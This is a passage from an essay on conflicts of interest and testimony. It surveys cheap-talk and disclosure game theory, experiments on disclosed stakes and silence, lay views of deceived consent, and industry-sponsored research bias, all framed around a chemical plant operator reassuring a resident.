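| Seller of gas alarms | 0.6% | 12% |

McBrayer's *Caveat Auditor* argues that a conflict of interest can be a defeater, and the example of the operator that usually says its plant is safe illustrates this with numbers. However, the resident has to guess how often such an operator would call a dangerous plant safe. Game theorists try to work this out from what the operator wants and how it expects people to respond.

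### Talk that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and sends a message. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when sending them doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff and the listener can't verify them. The model's solutions are equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the listener interprets each message correctly given how the speaker uses it.

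If the operator wants as much trust as possible regardless of how safe its plant is, cheap talk conveys no information. If "safe" earned more trust than "dangerous", every operator would say "safe", and the word would no longer be evidence of safety. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a model in which even hostile parties want the other side to cooperate.

Sobel and Crawford's model also covers speakers whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. Suppose a town has to decide how much to let a plant expand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plant's safety is equally likely to be anywhere on the same scale, and the town wants the expansion to match it. The operator always wants 0.05 more expansion than the town would choose if it knew how safe the plant was, and this gap is the operator's bias. Because accidents are expensive, the operator doesn't want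 a huge expansion of a dangerous plant either. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual expansion and the one it wants.

The operator can't credibly report its exact safety level. If the town took such reports at face value, an operator at 0.40 would say 0.45, and the town would learn to expect this. But the operator can credibly say which of a few broad ranges its plant falls in. The town then allows the expansion at the midpoint of the reported range. An operator exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between them, or it would misreport, so the expansion it wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range must therefore be 0.2 longer than the one below it, which is four times the bias.

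If there are three ranges, their lengths are x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. They have to add up to 1, so x is about 0.13. The operator therefore has three messages that the town can tell apart:

- "poor", for safety from 0 to 0.13, after which the town allows 0.07;
- "fair", from 0.13 to 0.47, after which it allows 0.30; and
- "good", from 0.47 to 1, after which it allows 0.73.

A fourth message is impossible because the differences in length alone would add up to 1.2. The town's estimate is wrong by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.25 if it heard nothing.

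Claims of high safety are the vaguest. An operator with a terrible plant can say so quite precisely, because hardly any operator with a better plant would want to make the same report. "Good" has to cover more than half the scale, because if it covered less, operators of middling plants would be tempted to use it.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the same mathematics with the bias running the other way, so the vague messages fall at the opposite end. In either version, p distinguishable messages are possible only if 2 × bias × p × (p − 1) is less than 1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two are impossible and the operator can convey nothing. Dean also points out that the operator could use any words as messages, even the names of football teams. There is always an equilibrium in which the operator talks at random and the town ignores it, so the calculation gives only the most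 that the town could learn from the operator's word. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that equilibria made of ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

An expert can be biased without being selfish. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, model an expert who knows how much damage pollution will do and wants what is best for everyone. Each polluter counts only the damage to itself, while the expert counts the damage to all of them. Suppose, in their illustrative example, that there are ten polluters and each unit of damage costs each of them 0.01. Even if it knew the truth, each polluter would emit about 91 per cent of what it would emit if pollution were harmless, while the expert would want it to emit 50 per cent. The polluters realise that the expert would gain by exaggerating, so they ignore the warnings.

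Colo and Pommey find that communication tends to fail when there are many polluters, when each suffers little from the damage, and when there is little uncertainty about the damage. The last condition matters because a bias does more harm when the range of plausible answers is narrow. They apply the model to climate change, though they believe that climate scientists tell the truth. Their explanation requires the public to suspect scientists of adjusting their reports to change people's behaviour. In the model, a public that believed scientists simply report what they find would have no reason to ignore them.

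### Evidence that the operator can show or withhold

The outcome can be very different if the operator has more than words, such as an inspection certificate that it can withhold but not forge. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He may conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false claims. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium the buyer learns everything relevant to her decision. He acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

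Suppose the plant's safety level is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal chances. The operator has a certificate that proves the level, and it wants the public to think the level is as high as possible. If no operator ever showed its certificate, the public would assume the average, 2.5, so operators at levels 3 and 4 would do better by showing theirs. Only operators at 1 and 2 would then stay silent, so the public would take silence to mean an average of 1.5, and operators at 2 would show their certificates too. The public would then take silence to mean 1, so an operator at level 1 would gain nothing by hiding its certificate.

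In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman could always reveal everything, so anything else he says must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the truth would. But a buyer who interprets his reports correctly can't overestimate the product on average. Since she never makes an underestimate that could offset an overestimate, she can't overestimate it at all.

The buyer has to be able to tell that the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom says that his model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggests that others could drop this assumption by making the amount of evidence uncertain. Suppose the public thinks there is an even chance that the operator has no certificate, and the operator can't prove that it has none. A silent operator may then have nothing to show, in which case the expected level is 2.5, or it may be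 hiding a 1 or a 2. If operators at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, the public's estimate after silence is

(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 2) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.17.

An operator at level 2 does better by staying silent, while one at level 3 still shows its certificate. The two worst levels therefore stay hidden, and honest operators without a certificate lose a little because the public suspects them of hiding one.

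Operators can be led to disclose more if the public learns whether a certificate exists, even without learning its contents. In this example, operators at level 2 disclose if the public thinks the chance that they have a certificate is above two thirds. Operators at level 1 stay silent until the public is certain. A public log of which inspections took place, without their results, would therefore achieve much of what compulsory disclosure would, provided people are this suspicious of silence. Experiments would need to test whether they are.

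Uncertainty about why a speaker is silent can also help communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by Roger Myerson in which a speaker sends a message by carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives half the time. If no pigeon comes, the listener can't tell whether it got lost or the speaker never sent it. This lets the two communicate where they could not with reliable messages, and both are better off. The paper also shows that in the model with ranges, a small amount of random error improves the outcome for almost any bias. The case of the operator's certificate is different because the operator wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth, so uncertainty about its silence only helps it conceal what it knows.

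An operator that can't lie may still be able to choose which facts people see. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows her the most favourable ones. Suppose a leaflet has room for three of the plant's 20 inspection scores and lists a 10, a 9 and an 8. A careful reader should conclude that none of the other 17 is above 8, but she can't tell whether they are 7s or 2s.

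Similar reasoning explains how favourable evidence can count against the operator. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that a speaker wants to persuade her. He would probably have used strong evidence if he had it, so when he offers only weak evidence, she infers that he has nothing better. If the operator reports in the leaflet only that nobody was seriously hurt last March, the resident has reason to suspect that other months were worse.

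### What a biased expert's word can justify

*Testimonial justification under epistemic conflict of interest* (2024), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, uses game theory to defend a position between avoiding interested speakers and ignoring their conflict of interest. It argues that a hearer can justify some beliefs on testimony alone even when she knows that the speaker's aims conflict with hers, but that her beliefs will always be less accurate than the speaker's. The paper's example is a climate scientist who has good reasons to believe that two degrees of warming would lower global GDP by 10 percentage points. A hearer would typically be justified in believing a figure close to 10, but not 10 itself. The smaller the conflict, the closer her belief comes to the scientist's on average.

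In the town's decision, a bias of 0.05 gives the operator three usable messages, and the town's average error is 0.10. If the bias fell to 0.01, there could be seven messages, and the average error would fall to about 0.05. The town would still know less than the operator, but a good deal more than it did before the operator spoke.

The *Synthese* theory relies on an equilibrium that speakers and hearers reach only in the long run, after adjusting to each other. It treats scientific norms as the form this adjustment takes in practice. That seems plausible for climate scientists, who have had decades to develop such norms and whose audience hears from them repeatedly, but the resident may hear from the operator only once.

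Her belief also probably wouldn't rest on testimony alone. The town has to know how biased the operator is to know that "good" means 0.47 or higher. Suppose the town assumes a bias of 0.05 when the true bias is 0.5. The operator would then say "good" about 98 per cent of possible plants, and the town would estimate their average safety at 0.73 when it is about 0.51. A defender could answer that hearers can rely on an established practice for interpreting messages, so they needn't work out the bias themselves. But they would then need some reason to believe that this speaker follows the practice.

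### Repeated dealings, penalties and rivals

Operators that deal with the same town for years have more to lose from a lie. Suppose the town's trust is worth 1 million a year to the operator for the next 20 years. If the town would discover a lie at once and never trust the operator again, lying would cost the operator 20 million. Blume and colleagues report that Wojciech Olszewski (2004) found a stronger effect in a model where some speakers always tell the truth and the rest want to pass for them. If the rest want this strongly enough, all speakers reveal everything they know.

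An extra round of talk about a single decision can also help. According to Blume and colleagues, Krishna and Morgan (2004) showed that it can almost always leave both speaker and listener better off. In the first round, the speaker gives a rough answer, and the two exchange random messages that determine whether she will say more later. A speaker who dislikes that gamble reveals more at the start.

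Penalties discourage lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Milgrom's, where speakers can withhold information but can't lie, with models like Sobel and Crawford's, where they can lie without penalty. Most real operators are somewhere in between, since they can lie but might be penalized for it. Even a small penalty can help if it falls on the right operators. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, an arbitrarily small difference in what different senders lose by sending a message restores some of the information. By contrast, a flat fee for publishing a safety statement would not help the town tell operators apart if they all valued its trust equally.

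Rival experts can expose one another's lies. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two perfectly informed speakers with opposed interests, such as the operator and a company that wants to build houses on the same land. If the penalty for misreporting were prohibitive, the town could reach the right decision by relying on both speakers. If the penalty instead grows with the size of the lie, some of the truth stays hidden.

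Experts who share a stake can also check one another, but they keep more control over what the town learns. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) studies two experts who choose a test together and then report the result separately. If their reports disagree, the decision-maker takes an action that neither expert likes better than the one that would follow from the truth, so both report truthfully. But they choose the test that serves them best, so the operator's engineers might honestly report how the tank performs under pressure and never test it for corrosion. The check also works only if each expert decides alone whether to lie, because engineers who agree on a false result beforehand will give matching reports.

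### Where the models fail for one-off catastrophes

These remedies work less well when the danger is a rare disaster. The operator loses the full 20 million only if the town finds out about the lie immediately. If only a major leak would reveal it, and the chance of one is 1 in 200 each year, the operator's expected loss falls to about 1 million. Penalties also have an upper limit, because a company worth 50 million can't pay a billion in damages.

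The models also assume that the speaker knows the truth. An operator of a new kind of plant may have no idea how likely an explosion is but still want permission to build. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) adds speakers like this to the cheap talk model and finds that they change what informed speakers do. An uninformed speaker never sends certain messages, so a listener who hears one of them can at least be sure that the speaker knows something. The resident can't easily use this, because she would need to know which claims an ignorant operator would avoid.

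Milgrom's result is also less helpful here, because an operator can disclose only the evidence it has, and even twenty years without a major leak is little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The town could remain uncertain about that risk even if the operator published every document it owns.

Allowing too much expansion is worse than allowing too little when a plant might explode, but the town's decision so far has not reflected this. A town that fears disaster will respond to each message more cautiously. Suppose it allows the expansion 40 per cent of the way up each range instead of the one at the midpoint. Operators then have more reason to exaggerate, so the ranges have to change to keep them honest. With the same bias of 0.05, "good" now covers everything from 0.32 upwards, so the town learns less about the plants it most needs to tell apart.

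## Experiments on disclosed interests, silence and consent obtained by deception

In the models, a resident who knows what the operator stands to gain discounts its assurances by the right amount and treats its silence as bad news. Experimenters have tested whether real people do either. They have also asked people whether someone who agreed because of a lie has consented. Most philosophers think that such a person has not.

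### What disclosing a stake does to advice

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain describes the experiment in detail in his doctoral thesis. The 147 student participants acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value. About half of the estimators with these advisers saw a note in large bold type disclosing the conflict.

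One weakness of the jar experiment was that even advisers with no conflict undervalued the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion could happen to be closer to the true value. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second study, in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had a photograph, a map, the details of each house and as much time as they wanted, while advisers also knew what similar houses had sold for. Each pair stayed together for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

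| Averages | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice (true value $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coins: estimator's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: advice (true price about $190,000) | $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Houses: estimate | $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
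| Houses: estimator's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both studies, advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about their stake. In the coin study, their advice was $3.32 above their own private estimates when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Estimators moved further from the advice after a disclosure, though in the coin study this difference could have been due to chance. In the house study it was statistically significant, but still too small to make up for the extra exaggeration.

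After a disclosure, the average guess for the jars was almost exactly right, but the guesses were so scattered that individually they were less accurate. The house study is therefore better evidence of harm. Its estimators were about $39,000 too high on average with disclosure and $31,000 too high without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop in their pay with disclosure probably wasn't.

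Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing an interest. They may expect the listener to discount what they say and so raise their figure, or they may feel that misleading a listener who has been warned is acceptable. Follow-up studies summarised in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) support both explanations. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, though a smaller group made it less biased for fear that listeners would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. Participants also judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

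The problem for listeners is that a figure sticks in the mind even when they know it is suspect. In an unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. These warnings had no detectable effect on their answers. Even if the operator's stake were disclosed, the resident also wouldn't know how often such an operator would call a dangerous plant safe.

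### Why people follow advice they distrust

Disclosure can also change how free a listener feels to say no. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs of strangers. One person in each pair was the adviser, and the other, the chooser, could roll one of two dice for small prizes. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in an earlier test preferred it. Most advisers would get a roll only if the chooser took die B. Choosers saw the full list of prizes and chose in front of the adviser.

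When the adviser had this conflict, 42 per cent of choosers took the worse die if the adviser kept quiet about it, and 76 per cent did if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who heard the disclosure and the bad advice trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing, so they apparently took the disclosure as a request.

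Sah and her co-authors varied the conditions in five more experiments. They first raised the top prize from a $20 voucher to a $50 one, and disclosure increased the share of participants taking the worse die from 30 to 75 per cent. When they gave the adviser some real expertise, by adding a mystery prize to each die that only the adviser knew about, disclosure increased the share from 55 to 82 per cent.

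Other changes weakened the effect. In one experiment, 77 per cent took the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. When written instructions disclosed it instead, the figure was 60 per cent among those who believed the adviser knew they had been told, and 43 per cent among those who believed the adviser didn't know. Privacy also helped. After a disclosure, 71 per cent took the worse die in front of the adviser, but only 41 per cent kept that choice once the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Disclosure still did some harm to people who decided alone from the start, since 42 per cent of them took the worse die, compared with 12 per cent of those who heard no disclosure.

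People may also comply because refusing would imply that the adviser is corrupt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) call this "insinuation anxiety". In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues report, people imagined being patients and listened to a recorded doctor recommend a treatment. If the doctor said he would profit from it, they trusted him less but expected to feel more uncomfortable about turning him down. In the Los Angeles Times, the researchers also described a field test on passengers filling in a survey. When the man running the survey gave no advice, 8 per cent chose a lottery. When he recommended it, 20 per cent did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 per cent did.

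Elizabeth Anscombe remarked that it is an insult not to be believed, and people evidently feel pressure to avoid giving that insult. If the operator's manager sits at the resident's kitchen table, explains that his job depends on the expansion, and hands her a pen, her signature is poor evidence that she believes him. It is also less clearly voluntary than if she had signed alone, although nobody has threatened her.

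### When disclosure helps

*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) cites studies by Church and Kuang (2009), Koch and Schmidt (2010) and Sah (2019) in which disclosure improved the advice. Church and Kuang let people penalise biased advisers, while Koch and Schmidt had the same people deal with each other repeatedly, so advisers had a reputation to protect. The mathematical models would lead us to expect penalties and repeated dealings to be remedies.

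Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the good results of disclosure carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes her own advice, so her patient has no obvious lie to punish. Cain has some stake in this question because he helped run the experiments that found harm from disclosure, but the objection seems right about sincere but biased experts.

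In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) again used jars of coins, but let advisers build reputations and compete for clients. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete. The resident can't switch to another plant's engineers, so competition offers her little protection.

An adviser with no stake may help more. Robertson found that compulsory disclosure improved laypeople's performance when unbiased advisers were also available, but could worsen it when the conflicted adviser was giving sound advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Even then, disclosure seemed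 to work only if people knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was obviously biased, and they received both sets of advice at once. A resident who gets the operator's leaflet in March and an independent engineer's report in June might therefore not discount the leaflet enough.

Disclosing a stake does not always make people wary. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more and find the post more persuasive, though the effect was weaker when they stopped to think about the disclosure. Loewenstein and his co-authors cite a 2006 study in which more than 90 per cent of patients expressed little or no worry about drug companies' financial ties to researchers or their institutions.

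The field evidence on doctors is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of American laws that require disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The federal law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors. In states that post the payments publicly, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Perhaps doctors with small payments decided that the money wasn't worth the embarrassment. These studies measure what doctors and companies did, so they don't show whether any patient understood her doctor's advice better.

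### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The operator might disclose a stake to the resident, or say nothing and leave her to decide what the silence means. In Milgrom's theory, listeners who are told nothing assume the worst.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment on disclosure and silence in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses. Every sender had a number, so silence never meant there was nothing to report.

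The theory predicts that receivers will treat silence as a 1, so everybody with a higher number will show it. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and tended to hide low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so hiding a low number was often sensible. If a receiver treats silence as a 2.5, for example, a sender with a 2 gains half a point by keeping quiet. Receivers became more suspicious of silence when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

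The operator's neighbours have less reason for suspicion than these receivers, because they often don't know whether an inspection report exists. They also get less practice, since nobody tells them afterwards what was in the reports they never saw. A public log of inspections would show whether a report exists, but it protects people only if they treat an unpublished result as a bad sign. Many of these receivers gave a silent sender the benefit of the doubt even when they knew that something was missing. Compulsory publication doesn't depend on readers inferring that an unpublished result is bad.

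### Whether laypeople think deceived people consent

Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, asked American adults about people who agree to something because of a lie. In one story, Ellen makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank, who is married, tells her he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. Sommers asked 100 people whether Ellen gave consent, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Their average answer was 77, and the most common answer was 100. Only 12 per cent answered below 50.

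They still disapproved of Frank, rating his behaviour 85 for wrongness and him 13 for likeability on similar scales. The answers hardly changed when Sommers made Ellen the liar and Frank the victim. She found the same pattern in more than two dozen scenarios, including surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. In every one, the liar knew the other person would have refused if they had known the truth.

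Sommers's respondents seem to have meant more by "consent" than saying yes, though in everyday speech the word can mean only that. She got the same pattern with other wordings, such as whether Ellen, who did say yes, acted voluntarily or chose freely. She also found that most people think coercion and incapacity, unlike deception, invalidate consent. A person who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also says yes, so someone who denies that he consented must mean more by the word than that. The respondents seem to think that consent has to be free from pressure but can survive a good deal of misinformation.

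So Sommers's studies are evidence of what people think consent is, and she says that a survey of opinion can't settle what is morally right or what the law should be. But philosophers of consent also rely heavily on their own reactions to invented cases, such as the antique skis or the refugee in the shelter. If most people react differently, philosophers need to explain why their own reactions are more trustworthy. They could say that they have thought about what their judgments imply. Someone who agrees that Ellen consented, for example, may not have noticed that, if her consent was valid, Frank wronged her only by lying and not by sleeping with her.

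Perhaps respondents would accept that conclusion. Sommers notes that their judgements parallel an old legal distinction between lies about the nature of an act and lies about something more peripheral. Few people would say that the resident has consented to a chemical plant if the operator tells her she is signing a petition for a new bus stop. Many might say that she has consented if it tells her that a valve passed an inspection it failed, even though the failed valve could affect her lungs far more than anything else on the form.

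The deception in Sommers's experiments always involved outright lies, so her results don't show what people think about omissions, hidden stakes or sincere bias. But they do suggest, as she points out, that victims of deception may not complain if they believe they gave up their rights by agreeing. The resident might discover that the operator lied about the valve but assume that her signature still binds her.

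### Whether higher stakes raise the standard for knowing

People lost a few dollars at most on the dice and coins. In *Testing What's at Stake*, Croce and Poenicke argue that the standard for knowing something on another person's word rises with what the hearer stands to lose. In their example, James, an art restorer, asks a passer-by, Letizia, the way to the Vatican Museums. In one version he is on holiday, and in the other he is late for an interview for the director's job. She gives him the same correct directions both times. Croce and Poenicke think he can take her word when he is on holiday, but that before the interview he doesn't know the way until he has checked a map or a street sign.

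In their numerical version of the example, James needs a probability of 0.85 that the directions are right when he is on holiday, and 0.95 before the interview. Letizia's own evidence supports the directions at 0.96, which meets both thresholds, so the difficulty must be whether he can rely on her to pass that evidence on. Suppose he thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that she is honest and well informed, and assumes that her directions are wrong otherwise. His probability is then 0.98 × 0.96, or about 0.94, which is high enough for the holiday but too low for the interview.

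If this is right, both main views of testimony need changing. Non-reductionists would have to accept that a hearer's practical situation can take away her right to believe a speaker, even if she has no reason to doubt him. Reductionists would have to ask for more evidence of reliability when more is at stake. One could object that James knows the way in both cases and just has more reason to double-check before the interview. Croce and Poenicke look for support in earlier experiments on when people will say that somebody knows something. They ran no experiments themselves and call for direct tests on testimony.

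The resident doesn't have to wait for those tests. She needs a stronger assurance about her lungs than she would about noise, whether a possible gas leak deprives her of knowledge or only makes it reckless to act on what she knows.

### From small sums to serious dangers

Nobody can ethically run these experiments with a real danger of death, so the results may not all hold when lives are at stake. People deciding about a chemical plant have more reason to think hard than people guessing the value of a jar, but their advisers also have more reason to mislead them. Sah and her co-authors found that more valuable prizes didn't protect people who heard a disclosure. Careful thought helps only if people know how far to discount what they hear. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced audiences, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, than for patients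 or home buyers. A council that deals with several operators a year may resemble the first group, but because disasters are rare, it would learn very little about which operators to believe.

The student advisers were anonymous and had no careers to lose, so they may have exaggerated more freely than licensed engineers would. Someone reading a leaflet at home is also under less social pressure than someone choosing a die while a stranger watches, and the pressure should be lower still in a secret ballot. But at a public meeting where the plant's workers are her neighbours, the pressure could be much greater than in the experiments.

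A vote can also cancel out some individual mistakes, because people who fear a plant too much offset people who fear it too little. That would have helped the coin estimators, whose scattered guesses averaged close to the truth after a disclosure. But the people pricing houses still guessed too high on average, even after reading exactly how their advisers made money, so a vote would not have corrected their error.

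## Sponsored research and past public reassurances

The advisers in these experiments had a few dollars at stake, but drug companies have far more. Medical journals usually state who paid for a study, so researchers can compare what sponsored and unsponsored scientists report about the same kinds of product.

### What sponsored studies report

Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in every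 100 of the other studies had favourable results and 60 had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 76 and 80. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

Lundh and colleagues found no sign that sloppy work explained the sponsored studies' results. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how patients were assigned to treatments, how dropouts were tracked, or how outcomes were chosen for reporting. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But these checks would not catch a carefully run trial that makes a new drug look good by comparing it with too low a dose of an old one, nor would they reveal trials that nobody published.

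Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals. They could identify unpublished trials because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and say in advance how they will analyse the data. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in journals, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three appeared as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 per cent had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51 per cent of the registered trials positive.

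Each of the 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, but the average benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than it was. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. For nine of the 11 trials that looked positive, the article left out the disappointing result on the main outcome that the company had chosen beforehand. For the other two, the article gave that result less prominence than a better one.

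Reporting improved after medical journals and American law began to require more openness about trials. In 2022, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials of four newer antidepressants, up from 11 per cent for older ones, and had exaggerated the drugs' benefit by half as much. But for one of the four, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones. Readers who assumed that unpublished results were bad would still have needed to know that those five trials existed.

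The gap can be much wider when experts sum up a whole field. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Once Barnes and Bero accounted for those ties, a review's quality, its date and whether it was peer reviewed made no detectable difference to its conclusion.

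Review authors with ties to the tobacco industry were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94 per cent compared with 13 per cent). *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news item, overstated the difference by reporting an odds ratio of 88 as "88 times more likely". It also reported that three quarters of the reviews didn't disclose who had funded them, so most readers couldn't discount the conclusions on that basis.

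### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Tobacco money may have led these authors to their views, or the companies may have looked for authors who already held them. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that selecting researchers for their views can mislead a whole field even if no individual is corrupt.

Their example is a group of drugs that doctors gave to heart patients to suppress irregular heartbeats. Such irregularities often come before a heart attack, so it seemed reasonable to think that suppressing them would save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned that the drugs could make the problem worse. His group judged them by whether patients died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to establish rather than years.

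Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference they held on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose methods suited the companies published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, until scientists without industry money were using the same methods. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens, possibly hundreds, of thousands of people.

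Morganroth had held his views before any company paid him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

To show that unconscious bias isn't needed either, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding has no effect on anyone's judgement. It has 20 researchers and works like this:

1. Each researcher chooses between giving a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Researchers measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better than it is to some and worse to others.
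2. In each round, researchers use whichever option they think better, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer who replaces them learns a method from someone already in the field, and is more likely to learn it from those who run more trials.
4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

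Even modest company funding makes the field less likely to settle on the truth. As a rough calculation, suppose everyone runs 75 trials a round, and three of the 20 researchers use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 15 per cent chance of learning that method. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the three, the chance rises to 29 per cent, and it keeps rising as more newcomers qualify for the money.

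Public funding can make this worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent agency that supported the most productive researchers, the agency gave much of its money to researchers the company had made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored industry-funded work when deciding whom to support. The company had no effect if all researchers used the same method, because it could not then select researchers by method.

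Selection of this kind undermines the natural habit of judging experts by their sincerity. Suppose the resident knew that the engineer the operator sent to reassure her believed every word and would say the same for nothing. She could rule out lying, but she still wouldn't know how the operator chose him. Suppose that, of ten honest engineers, nine would call the plant safe if it were safe and two would do so if it were dangerous. If she starts out thinking the plant is equally likely to be safe or dangerous and picks an engineer at random, hearing "safe" should raise her confidence that it is safe to 82 per cent. If the operator asks all ten first and sends her one who thinks the plant is safe, she will hear "safe" whether or not it is, and her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

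She can therefore discount what he says without insulting him. Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists who call distrust of people like them "completely irrational", because they have the same education, training and ethics as their colleagues in universities. The scientists may be right about those similarities, but a company can still get the answers it wants by choosing among equally honest people.

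### What sponsors contribute

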